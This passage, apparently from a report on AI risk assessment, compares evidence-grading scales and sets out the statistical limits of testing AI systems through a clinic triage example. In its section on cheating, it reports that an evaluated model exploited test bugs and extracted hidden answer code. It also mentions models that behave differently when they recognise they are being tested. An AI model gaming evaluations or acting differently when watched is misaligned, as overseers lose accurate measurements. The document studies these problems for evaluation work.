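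GRADE also rates certainty separately from the strength of a recommendation. In an example from Schünemann and colleagues, high-quality trials showed that adding chemotherapy to radiotherapy for lung cancer extends life by a few months on average but also adds harm and burden, so a panel may recommend it only weakly. A panel can also make a strong recommendation when certainty is low.

### Keeping confidence and likelihood apart

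US intelligence analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2015). The directive has seven bands of likelihood, from "almost no chance" (1–5%) to "almost certain" (95–99%). Unlike the IPCC's bands, they do not overlap. Analysts may base their confidence on the logic of the argument, the quantity and quality of the sources, and their own understanding of the topic. They must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, as in "An attack is likely, with high confidence", because readers may merge the two into one stronger claim.

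The directive does not define high, moderate or low confidence. A paper from the National Intelligence University (2024), written in 2019, found that most agencies agreed on the three levels but not on how to choose between them. All of them put the quality of sources first. Some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance that someone was deceiving them. Most reports seemed to end up at "moderate". Under the directive, an analyst could defend either "low" or "moderate" for the Polish test.

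The same paper argues that likelihood and confidence are separate judgements that still limit each other. It calls it nonsensical to say that one country "almost certainly will invade" another and then to claim low confidence. The point also applies to very small probabilities, which matter more in safety work. Suppose a consultant believes that the assistant misses 0.1% of Polish emergencies, but gives one chance in five that he has misjudged the system and the rate is really 10%. His probability for the next message is then

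(0.8 × 0.001) + (0.2 × 0.10) ≈ 2.1%,

which is about twenty times the figure he started with. When a register shows a tiny probability beside a low confidence grade, someone should ask whether the assessor has included the chance of being wrong.

### Letting the weakest aspect decide

The engineering scale comes from a 2009 paper by Roger Flage and Terje Aven. *Concerns, challenges and directions of development for the issue of representing uncertainty* (Flage, Aven and colleagues, 2014) restates the scale's criteria for the strength of knowledge behind a probability.

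| Aspect | Strong | Weak | The test in Polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | Very reasonable | Strong simplifications | Weak: patients are assumed to write like the nurse |
| Data | Plentiful and reliable | Missing or unreliable | Medium |
| Experts | Broad agreement | Lack of agreement | Medium |
| Understanding | Good, with accurate models | Poor, with bad models or none | Medium: the vendor's explanation is unchecked |

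Knowledge is strong if all four aspects are strong, weak if any one is weak, and medium otherwise. On this scale, the knowledge behind the Polish figure is weak.

Goerlandt and Reniers (2017), in *Evidence assessment schemes for semi-quantitative risk analyses*, found the original wording ambiguous. In their example, the assumptions are reasonable and the experts agree, but there are no data and the models predict badly. One assessor could rate this evidence weak because it meets two conditions for "weak", while another could rate it medium because it lies between the extremes. Flage and Aven replied that assessors should rate each aspect as strong, medium or weak and use the lowest rating as the overall rating.

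That removes the ambiguity but makes the scale severe. Four aspects with three ratings each give 3⁴ = 81 combinations, of which only one counts as strong, 2⁴ − 1 = 15 as medium, and the remaining 65 as weak. The rule also rewards analysts for leaving things out. Goerlandt and Reniers point out that an analyst with strong data, experts and assumptions who uses no model can claim strong knowledge, but if a colleague adds a crude model to the same evidence, the grade drops to weak.

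Critics also object that terms such as "much" data and "broad" agreement are open to interpretation. Even specialists have copied the criteria wrongly. Goerlandt apologised for an earlier paper that required all the conditions for "weak" to hold, when any one is enough.

Flage and colleagues make the grading less severe by asking how much each assumption matters. For example, if analysts assume that a gas leak will ignite at once, as in the study of the plant near Stavanger, they should also work out the expected number of deaths if ignition takes 30 seconds. If the result barely changes, the assumption is not critical, however poor it is. At the clinic, the nurse could rewrite her 200 messages with misspellings and bits of English. A rise in misses from 3% to 4% would mean that her good spelling hardly matters, while a rise to 15% would reveal the clinic's most urgent gap.

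Later researchers have put numbers on the scale. Bani-Mustafa, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *A practical approach for evaluating the strength of knowledge*, divide assumptions, data and understanding into smaller items, score each item against guidelines and take a weighted average. They tried the method on risk models of nuclear power plants. Expert agreement is not one of their three main attributes. In a crude version for the Polish test, with weak = 1, medium = 2, strong = 3 and equal weights, the score is

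(1 + 2 + 2) / 3 ≈ 1.7,

which is closer to medium than to weak. An average lets decent data make up for a bad assumption. That is reasonable if the assumption hardly affects the result and dangerous if it does, so the sensitivity check has to come first under either rule. Askeland, Flage and Aven (2017), in *Moving beyond probabilities*, adapted the criteria to security, where many experts refuse to give probabilities at all.

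An older system, NUSAP, keeps the scores separate. Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz presented it in *Uncertainty and Quality in Science for Policy* (1990). The letters stand for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree, all of which should accompany a figure. For the Polish test, the numeral is 3, the unit is per cent of urgent messages in Polish, and the spread is 1 to 6. The assessment is an overall judgement of reliability. The pedigree describes where the figure came from. It is scored from 0 to 4 on theory, data, acceptance by peers and consensus among colleagues, where a 4 for consensus means that "all but cranks" accept the result.

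The Polish test might score 1 for theory, since it is a count with no theory behind it, and 4 for data, since it is an experiment. It might score 1 each for acceptance and consensus, because hardly anyone has seen it. The four separate scores let a reader see what is missing, which a single word such as "low" would not. But the original table gives experimental data a 4 and field data only a 3. The clinic should reverse that order, because real messages from patients would be better evidence than the ones the nurse made up.

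### Where the scales part

All three main scales put the Polish test at or near the bottom, mainly because one nurse is a poor substitute for the patients. The clinic, however, grades the risk as partly known, the second best of its four grades. The three scales start to differ when new evidence arrives.

| New evidence | IPCC | GRADE | Flage and Aven |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | Low | Low | Weak |
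| The nurse writes 1,000 more messages, and the rate stays at 3% | Low | Moderate | Weak |
| Five more outsiders estimate 2% to 5% | Perhaps medium | Low | Weak |
| The vendor proves that scarce Polish training data causes the misses | Perhaps medium | Low | Weak |
| The assistant misses 9 of 300 real emergencies in Polish | Medium | Moderate | Medium |

These grades involve judgement, but their pattern follows from the scales' rules. With 1,200 messages, the range narrows to about 2% to 4%, which removes the GRADE penalty for imprecision, but the larger sample gives no support to the assumption that patients write like the nurse. More opinions can help only on the IPCC scale, because GRADE has no criterion for expert agreement and the engineering grade still depends on its weakest aspect. A proven cause counts as evidence on the IPCC scale but addresses neither of the two GRADE penalties.

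Only the real messages improve all three grades, and they are the hardest evidence to get because few patients write in Polish. A manager who wanted a better grade quickly could choose GRADE and ask the nurse for another thousand messages. An organisation should therefore choose its scale before collecting the evidence.

### Do the grades work?

Different people grading the same evidence should reach the same grade, and findings with high grades should hold up better than those with low grades. Researchers have tested GRADE for both properties.

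Mustafa and colleagues tested repeatability in *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence of quantitative evidence syntheses* (2013). They trained 10 students of research methods and 15 members of the GRADE working group, and asked them to rate the evidence for 16 outcomes, first by overall impression and then by following the GRADE steps. On a scale where 1 means perfect reliability, the students' score rose from 0.31 to 0.66 with GRADE, and the members' rose from 0.27 to 0.72. Other raters may agree less, since all 25 had just been trained and 15 belonged to the group that developed the method. Berkman and colleagues (2013) found that agreement between raters varied with the complexity of the evidence. This may be a problem for AI, where a file may contain benchmark scores, incident reports and a vendor's letter.

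Schünemann and colleagues accept that trained raters will sometimes disagree for good reasons, but argue that GRADE makes the disagreement visible. Two raters who grade the same evidence "low" and "moderate" can discover that they differ only about indirectness, and discuss that.

The results on informativeness are worse. In *The predictive validity of quality of evidence grades for the stability of effect estimates was low* (2015), Gartlehner and colleagues started with Cochrane reviews that had reached a high grade and prepared 160 documents presenting evidence of varying quality on the same questions. Professional reviewers graded the documents without relying on the final answer. The team then checked whether each estimate agreed with the one in the full review.

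The concordance index measures how well the grades predicted which estimates would hold up. It is the probability that a randomly chosen estimate that held up had a better grade than one that did not, with ties counting as half. Random grading would score 0.5 and a perfect scale would score 1. The grades scored between 0.56 and 0.58. Estimates with high grades held up less often than people expected, and those with low grades held up more often.

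GRADE's supporters could reply that the study tested a version used by US review centres, not the standard one. They could add that a low grade means only that the estimate may be wrong, and that a weak study can be right by luck. A stable estimate can also be wrong, because later trials may repeat an earlier bias. These points explain only part of the result. Readers expect a finding graded "high" to last, and if the grade barely predicts that, it is safer to treat it as a list of known faults in the evidence than as a forecast.

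Research on the IPCC scale has mostly looked at how authors use it. O'Reilly (2022), in *Uncertainty*, recounts that the panel's three working groups long followed different practices. For the fourth assessment report, each could in effect choose its own approach. An outside review in 2010 recommended that all three describe evidence and agreement, and IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2010) lists consistency between the groups as a goal of the new guidance. Mach and colleagues (2017) found that authors used the graded terms more often and in greater variety in the fifth report than in the fourth. Janzwood (2020) found a further increase in later special reports. These counts show that authors adopted the scale, but not whether two teams with the same evidence would choose the same level.

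O'Reilly also describes how the language affects what gets into a report. Findings that authors cannot grade tend not to become "key findings". The fourth report noted rapid changes in ice flow only as an omission from its assessments, although people who plan sea defences need to know about the worst cases. At the meeting to approve a 2021 report, Saudi Arabia's delegates slowed the proceedings by repeatedly challenging statements that lacked graded or numerical wording. German delegates argued several times that plain facts needed no grade. A company could use a grading scale in the same way, by forbidding anyone to mention a risk to the board until someone has graded it.

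In *An Evaluation of the treatment of risk and uncertainties*, Aven and Renn (2015) criticised the IPCC guidance from a risk science perspective. O'Reilly summarises their complaint as saying that the guidance lacks clear concepts of risk and uncertainty. Mach and colleagues, who include several IPCC insiders, defend the guidance as a common approach that authors can apply to many kinds of evidence. Both may be right, because a vague scale that everyone uses is still easier to criticise and improve than a private impression.

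### Which criteria suit AI systems

In an August 2026 paper that re-analysed a test of résumé screening, Wilson and colleagues apply Flage and Aven's criteria to AI. None of the fairness studies in their initial review had formally described epistemic uncertainty. They grade the knowledge behind their own case as weak, even though it had about nine million data points. The test relied on strong simplifications, such as using résumés that varied little and leaving out human reviewers, and experts do not agree on what counts as harm.

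They also express the uncertainty as a range, putting the chance of discrimination between 20% and 57%. This range understates the real uncertainty because it is based on only two definitions of discrimination, and a stricter definition would raise the upper limit.

In their summary, they then rate moderate harm with high uncertainty as "very high risk". Under the criteria they reproduce from Aven, moderate consequences with weak knowledge are an example of *moderate* risk, and only cases that could have extreme consequences are "very high". Some of their measurements were extreme, which might justify the label, but they do not make that argument in the summary. This shows how easily a low knowledge grade can change a severity rating when someone merges the two.

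Of the GRADE criteria, indirectness probably transfers best to AI. Much of the evidence about AI comes from standard tests that differ from actual use, and GRADE lets assessors lower the grade for that difference. Imprecision carries over unchanged, as does publication bias, which may be worse in AI. BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* notes that missing results are a bigger problem when industry pays for most of the published studies. AI vendors choose which of their own tests to release, so an assessor can ask a vendor for a list of every test it ran, including those it did not publish.

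The reasons for raising a grade are also useful. If misses rise steadily as the nurse adds more spelling mistakes, the pattern resembles a dose effect and strengthens the case that unusual wording causes the problem. The starting grade, which depends on the type of study, matters less. Medicine needs randomised trials partly because nobody can treat the same patient twice from the same starting point, but the clinic can send the assistant the same message in English and in Polish and compare the results.

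Understanding needs to be graded by the lower standard in the clinic's second question, because on a strict reading of Flage and Aven, almost every grade for a large language model would be weak. A scale that gives every risk the same grade cannot help anyone choose between them.

Expert agreement is the criterion to treat with most suspicion. It carries weight in climate science because different groups can study the same climate with different instruments and models. Experts on a new AI system may all have read the same vendor's report and the same few blog posts. Statisticians have a simple formula for what such agreement is worth. If *n* experts make errors of similar size, and the correlation between any two experts' errors is ρ, their average is only as good as that of

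n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent experts. For five experts and a correlation of 0.8, that is 5 / 4.2, or about 1.2. Nobody at the clinic can measure ρ, but the assessors can list their sources, which shows how many of them rely on the same one.

Age should be a separate criterion. The intelligence directive lists the "age and continued currency of information" among the things that affect a source's quality. A ten-year-old medical trial still concerns the same human body, but ten studies of AI assistants may concern ten models that are no longer sold. Pooling those studies would give a precise error rate that applies to no current product. Assessors can still treat them as indirect evidence. If all ten found more misses in less common languages, the clinic has good reason to expect the same of the next model, but it would still have to measure the rate.

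## What lowers confidence in tests of AI systems

A larger sample reduces only the effect of chance variation on a test result. AI tests have several other weaknesses that more trials do not fix, such as the nurse's overly correct Polish, and some are discovered only after people have relied on the result for months.

AI tests seem to have no equivalent of GRADE's list of reasons for lowering confidence, so the deductions suggested here are provisional. They depend on the claim, because a fault that invalidates evidence that a model cannot do something may not affect evidence that it can.

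### Tests of something other than the harm

Suppose the clinic's supplier reports that its next model answers 94% of 2,000 medical exam questions correctly. With so many questions, chance would move the score by only about one percentage point either way. But unlike exam questions, patients' messages are often untidy and missing relevant facts. The score measures medical knowledge but not how often an emergency goes unread, which is what the clinic wants to know.

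"Construct validity" is how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks with a team of 29 experts and found recurring problems in what the benchmarks set out to measure, the tasks they used and how they scored answers. These problems weakened the claims people drew from the benchmarks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) adds that even a good test of ability does not measure risk, and that there is little guidance on how to work out risk from ability.

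*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) presents a statistical method for estimating a model's underlying abilities from many benchmark results. The method predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than approaches based on scaling laws, the formulas that relate performance to a model's size and training. But it predicts only benchmark scores, and evaluators must still work out what those scores imply about harm.

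An assessor can find the gap by writing out every step between the test and the harm. The model has to know that chest pain can be urgent, notice it in a rambling message and file the message correctly, and then a nurse has to open the folder. The exam covers only the first step. The clinic could also test several models on both the exam and a sample of its own messages, to see whether models with higher exam scores miss fewer emergencies. If nobody has made this comparison, the exam score is not a relevant measurement, and the risk stays uncertain. If the models rank in much the same order on both tests, it is fair to call the risk "partly known".

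### Novices in a laboratory

The difference between knowledge and performance matters a great deal in biology. Leading language models outperform experts on some written tests of laboratory knowledge, which raises the worry that they could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such help works in a real laboratory.

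Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and divided them at random. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading chatbots, without safety filters, and the other 76 could use only the internet. The participants worked without guidance for eight weeks on five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four people with chatbots did (5.2%), as did five people without them (6.6%).

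So few people finished that the comparison could hardly have shown whether or not chatbots help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with chatbots and 19% without. They calculated afterwards that if chatbots had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Doubling the odds would raise a success rate of 6.6% to about 12%, or nine or ten people out of 77.

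The researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Chatbots could therefore have hindered participants modestly or helped them substantially, and the estimated probability that they helped at all was about 85%. Participants with chatbots also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. The pooled analysis deserves some caution because the researchers designed it after seeing how few people had finished.

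The trial is good evidence that these chatbots did not make novices many times more successful at this kind of work. No written benchmark could have established this. The trial is weak evidence that the chatbots gave no help, and it provides no evidence about trained biologists. It also doesn't cover the whole route to harm, since the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the tasks. The researchers warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

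### Faulty and leaked questions

A test can also measure the right ability with bad questions. Developers had good reason to trust SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, because three experts had checked each problem before OpenAI published the set in 2024. Developers used it widely to track how well models write software, an ability OpenAI also tracks when deciding what safeguards a model needs.

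OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had failed to solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one, the automatic check required a specific function name that wasn't in the problem, so a model could write working code and still fail. The faulty problems make up about 16% of the full set. There may be more, because the audit left out the problems that the model solved consistently.

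The second fault was leakage. The problems and their solutions were public, and models had seen some of them in training. OpenAI had one model question three others, for up to 15 turns per problem, to find out what they remembered. All three could reproduce the original solution or the exact wording of some problems, and one needed only a problem's identification number.

Overly strict checks make a model look less able than it is, while leaked answers make it look more able. An assessor can't assume that these errors cancel, because nobody knows the size of either. Which error matters more depends on the risk. Overly strict checks lead assessors to underestimate the risk that a model might be able to write malicious software, and leaked answers lead them to underestimate the risk that it will write bad code for a hospital.

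OpenAI advised developers to switch to another set, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited it. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws OpenAI's advice. An automatic filter first picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of these broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. Nobody reviewed the other 445 as closely, so the true share could be higher.

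The best models had by then reached a score of 80.3%. With 731 tasks, chance variation adds about three points either way. The broken tasks add far more doubt. If *s* is the share of all tasks that a model passed and *f* is the share that are broken, then its score on the sound tasks is at least

(s − f) / (1 − f) = (0.803 − 0.30) / 0.70 ≈ 72%,

which would be the case if it had passed every broken task. At the other extreme it could have passed every sound task and scored 100%. The usual interval of 77% to 83% is therefore much too narrow, and it would have looked equally respectable on the day before the audit.

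The clinic can check its test by asking two doctors to relabel the messages without seeing how the assistant filed them. They should review all the failures and a random sample of the successes, because an audit of failures alone finds only the faults that lower the assistant's score. The doctors will not always agree. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that when the research firm SemiAnalysis examined grading in November 2026, human experts had agreed with each other only 71% of the time on one reference set.

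Testers can check whether test questions have leaked into a model's training data by writing new questions and seeing whether the score drops. The clinic's messages are private, so they are unlikely to have leaked unless the supplier's contract allows it to train on them. If it does, a good result on last year's 10,000 messages would be weak evidence of how well the next model will handle new ones.

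If recounting without the faulty test items leads to the same decision, the confidence grade can stay the same. If staff know roughly how many items are faulty but not which ones, a known risk should drop to partly known. If the answers may have leaked and there are no fresh questions for comparison, the risk is uncertain.

### When a model cheats

In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published its assessment of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

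When a model cheats on a task, evaluators have to decide how to score it. A model that solves two of ten tasks honestly, fails three and cheats on five has a success rate of 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if those five tasks are excluded, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The same decision changed METR's estimates by much more.

| Treatment of cheating | Invented example | Time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% interval |
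|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 2 of 10 | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 2 of 5 | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | 7 of 10 | Over 270 hours | None given |

None of the three ways to score an attempt in which a model cheats is clearly right. Counting the attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task without cheating. Counting it as a success gives credit for work the model did not do. Excluding it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR does not consider any of the resulting figures a robust measurement.

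A register entry of "11.3 hours (5 to 40)" would look careful but mislead readers. The interval shows how much the result might vary if cheating always counts as failure, but leaves out the doubt about whether it should. The 71-hour estimate comes from the same runs and lies well outside that interval, and the interval around 71 hours excludes 11.3. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares this to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 pounds for the same person in boots.

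The estimates would have been rough even for an honest model. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's interval for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, ran from 5 to 66 hours. That model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left few tasks that could show the limit of its ability.

METR did conclude that Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, so it did not have to choose among the three figures. The claim can therefore get a higher grade than the time horizon, although part of its support comes from the developer. OpenAI also had to approve the text before publication. METR understood this review to be about confidential information and changed no conclusions because of it, but it cautioned readers against treating the evaluation as robust formal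 oversight.

Detecting cheating requires reading what the model did, not only its score. METR had an AI system review the reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5, and found many cases of cheating (METR, *Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). Undetected cases will still count as successes. The assessor should calculate the result under every reasonable scoring rule and report all the results. If they would lead to different decisions, the risk is uncertain, however narrow the interval around any one of them.

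### Too little effort

A model may fail a test because the testers didn't bring out its full abilities. Ziosi and colleagues note that testers may allow less computing time, fewer attempts or poorer tools than later users will have. This matters most when the risk is misuse, because a person who wants to do harm can keep trying.

At the clinic, someone might try to trick the assistant into revealing another patient's message. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of working, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

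1 − (1 − 0.02)ᵏ.

If each attempt to attack an assistant independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 18% in ten attempts and about 98% in 200. A tester who stops after ten will probably see no success and may report that the assistant is secure.

Testers can detect this fault by increasing their effort, for example by doubling the number of attempts or giving the model better tools. If the success rate still rises, they have found only a lower bound on the model's ability. Developers can also share what they know about getting the best performance from their own model. OpenAI's answers to a checklist raised METR's confidence that its measurements of GPT-5 were not misleading.

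In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with chatbots never uploaded a picture to them, which suggests that they missed some possible help. But people who used the chatbots more did no better at growing cells, the only task for which the researchers checked this. Skilled users might have done better, but the trial doesn't show by how much.

A perfect test score can understate an AI system's ability, because a test can't measure ability beyond its hardest task. In a late 2026 test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a model broke into a simulated company network on all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The institute had spent five months building the network. AISI said the result showed the model's minimum capability and that its real ability was probably higher.

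A claim that a model cannot do something should be graded no better than uncertain until testers find that more effort no longer produces more success. Low testing effort hardly affects the grade for a claim that a model can do something, since one genuine success is enough. Some models also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested, which weakens any result that depends on their good behaviour.

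### Conditions unlike those of use

AISI's test result may also overstate the danger. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* lists the test's limits. The network had no real users and no security team defending it, and the testers had removed the safeguards that the public version has. A technical error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. The result is strong evidence that the model can navigate a complicated network on its own, but much weaker evidence that a criminal using the public version could break into a well-defended company.

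Tests of office and research work have a similar problem, because the tasks are usually self-contained and a computer can check the answers. METR added longer, more open-ended tasks in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Models did worse where the work called for judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

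*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, according to the same update, recent models can complete work that takes a person about a week if the task has a clear answer. Yet TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's agents completed only 35% of the company's own four-to-eight-hour research tasks without human help in October 2026, up from 13% in March.

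The commentator Ramez Naam thinks that such data discredit the benchmark charts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he calculates that, at an 80% success rate, estimates based on METR's benchmark give task lengths 33 times those of the tasks AI completes inside OpenAI. Part of the difference arises because METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, while an expert who already knows the project may be up to ten times as fast. Adjusting for a tenfold difference would leave a factor of about three, and Naam's benchmark figure is an extrapolation. The charts may fairly record performance on benchmark tasks but be a poor guide to work inside a company, and risk assessors need to distinguish the two.

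To find such differences, the assessor can list how the test departs from normal use and ask whether each departure makes the result look better or worse. The clinic's test fed the assistant one message at a time, but some patients describe an emergency in three short messages. Ziosi and colleagues point out that results may also change with slight differences in wording or set-up, so staff could rephrase the assistant's instructions in five ways and run the same 1,000 messages with each version. If the error rate went from 0.6% to 3%, the wording of the instructions would create more uncertainty than a larger sample could remove.

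One important unchecked difference between the test and real use should lower the grade from "known" to "partly known". If the difference could plausibly change the result by a factor of several, "uncertain" is the better grade. If the claim is that errors are rare, the clinic doesn't have to lower the grade for a difference that can only make the test harder than real use.

### Changes after the test

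The clinic's rule of lowering a known risk's grade after an update works only if staff notice the update. Staff can ask the supplier for the exact version and rerun a fixed set of messages every week. If the number of different answers rises beyond the usual variation, they have reason to ask questions, even if the error rate looks the same.

An assessor can sometimes carry a finding over to a new version of a model. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR started from its earlier conclusion that modest improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to create certain severe risks. It judged that nothing critical had changed in how the model was built, what its training rewarded or what it could do in the world. It also measured the new model's time horizon at about 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the trend. A supplier's assurance that little has changed would be much weaker evidence without the new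 measurement.

When a new model is much more capable than its predecessor, assessors can't apply the older model's test results to it. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into AISI's simulated network, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 full attempts. An assessor who had tested only Sol would have had an accurate result for that model but a badly outdated view of what AI could do. After the AISI results, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

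Reassuring results tend to become outdated faster than alarming ones, because newer models are usually more capable. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and its participants mostly used models from that spring and early summer, with GPT-5 available only for the last two weeks. By July 2026, OpenAI was treating all three models in its GPT-5.6 family as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). That label does not show that novices now succeed more often in a laboratory, but the trial's upper limit of 2.62 applies to the older chatbots, and there is no sound way to adjust it for the newer ones. The help a current model could give a novice is therefore an uncertain risk, and the trial is indirect evidence about it.

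## Calculating the doubt that remains after testing

Even a test with none of these faults leaves some doubt, because another sample of messages would have given a slightly different count. Statistics can measure that part of the doubt, but it is harder to estimate the chance that the test, or the argument built on it, is wrong in a way that doesn't show in the count.

### What chance leaves open

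The clinic's assistant misplaced 84 of 12,000 booking requests (0.7%) and missed six of 200 test emergencies in Polish (3%). The 95% interval for the Polish miss rate runs from 1.1% to 6.4%. The lower end is the rate at which 200 messages would produce six or more misses only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which they would produce six or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The same method gives an interval of 0.56% to 0.87% for the booking error rate.

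When errors are rare, the width of the interval relative to the measured rate depends mostly on the number of errors. With *k* errors, the interval extends roughly 2/√*k* of the measured rate on either side, which is about 22% for 84 errors and 82% for six. To halve the relative width, the clinic needs about four times as many errors, and therefore about four times as many messages.

A common shortcut for the 95% confidence interval is p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n). It works for the booking errors (0.55% to 0.85%), but for the Polish test it gives 0.6% to 5.4%, and the upper end is a percentage point too low. If the test found no errors, the shortcut would give an interval from 0% to 0%, as if the system were perfect.

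A test without errors needs its own formula. Suppose staff collect 300 messages that mention chest pain, and the assistant files them all as urgent. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of a clean run of n messages is (1 − p)ⁿ. Staff want the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and therefore

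p ≈ 3 / n.

This is the rule of three. With no misses in 300 messages, the upper limit is about 1%. That result would be unlikely if the assistant missed more than 1% of chest pain messages, but it doesn't show that the assistant never misses one. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 messages without a miss, and lowering it to 0.01% takes 30,000, which is six years of the clinic's urgent messages.

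After one error, the number of messages staff need to support the same 1% limit rises to about 470. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, also found that each extra failure greatly increases the testing needed to support a claim.

The rule of three assumes that staff notice every miss. If they notice only 80% of them, the limit rises from 1% to 1.25%. The rule also assumes that the miss rate stays the same and that the trials are independent. Suppose a nurse wrote 30 messages and reworded each one until she had 300. If the assistant always treats rewordings alike, she has in effect run 30 trials, and the limit is 9.5%.

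Salako and Zhao found cases in which a test run with no failures gives less confidence than a run with some failures. A long run without failures may mean that the trials keep repeating the same easy case.

Finally, the messages have to resemble those in actual use. Suppose the 300 messages were all typed, while 10% of patients dictate theirs. The test shows nothing about dictated messages, so the most that staff can guarantee for all messages together is

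(0.9 × 1%) + (0.1 × 100%) = 10.9%.

If other evidence shows that the assistant misses at most 20% of dictated emergencies, the limit falls to 2.9%. Testing more typed messages would hardly change either figure.

### Doubt about the claim itself

"The assistant misses at most 1% of chest pain messages" is now a claim, and it may be false. Staff may have been lucky, or one of the assumptions may be wrong. The probability that the claim is false despite the evidence is the residual doubt, x. Let y be the failure rate in the claim. If the claim is true, the next message has at most a probability y of going wrong. If it is false, the assistant might, at worst, fail every time. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

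P(failure) ≤ (1 − x)y + (x × 1) = x + y − xy.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues derived this bound in a 2011 paper on conservative claims about software. With x = 5% and y = 1%, it is

0.05 + 0.01 − 0.0005 = 5.95%.

Most of this bound comes from the doubt. Even if further trials reduced y to zero, the bound would still be 5%. Staff would have to be more than 99.9% sure of the claim to guarantee a failure probability below 0.1% this way, and people are rarely that sure of anything they infer from a test.

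The bound is deliberately pessimistic. A person who thought every miss rate equally likely before the test would be 95% sure, after 300 clean trials, that the rate is below 1%. That person would put the chance of missing the next message at only 1 in 302, or 0.33%. The bound is 18 times as high because it assumes that the assistant misses every message whenever the claim is false.

A slide by Bloomfield (2024) on software for nuclear plants replaces this assumption with a cap on how bad the failure rate could be if the claim is wrong. If the clinic can show that the assistant never misses more than 10% of chest pain messages, the figure becomes

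(0.95 × 1%) + (0.05 × 10%) = 1.45%.

A cap is therefore worth a lot, but it is another claim, and somebody has to justify it.

A record of use without failures can also reduce the doubt. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes a guaranteed worst-case prediction that starts from the probability that a program has no faults. Suppose the clinic is 90% sure that the simple program that passes messages to the assistant has no faults, and the program has handled 10,000 messages correctly. The worst case is then a fault rare enough to have stayed hidden in those messages but common enough to show up in the next 10,000. Even so, the program has at least a 97% chance of handling the next 10,000 correctly.

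Without that initial 90%, the clean record would guarantee nothing. This makes the method less useful for the assistant itself, since nobody would seriously claim that a language model is free of faults. Salako and Zhao also found that if assessors start with too little confidence, even favourable tests will eventually make them less sure that the system is reliable enough.

### How doubts add up

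A decision to use an AI system usually depends on many claims. A safety case organises these claims and their evidence into an argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The clinic's case might need ten claims, including that doctors labelled the test messages correctly, that nurses open the routine folder every afternoon and that the supplier has not changed the model. Suppose the clinic is 95% sure of each one.

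If the claims are independent, the probability that all ten are true is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%.

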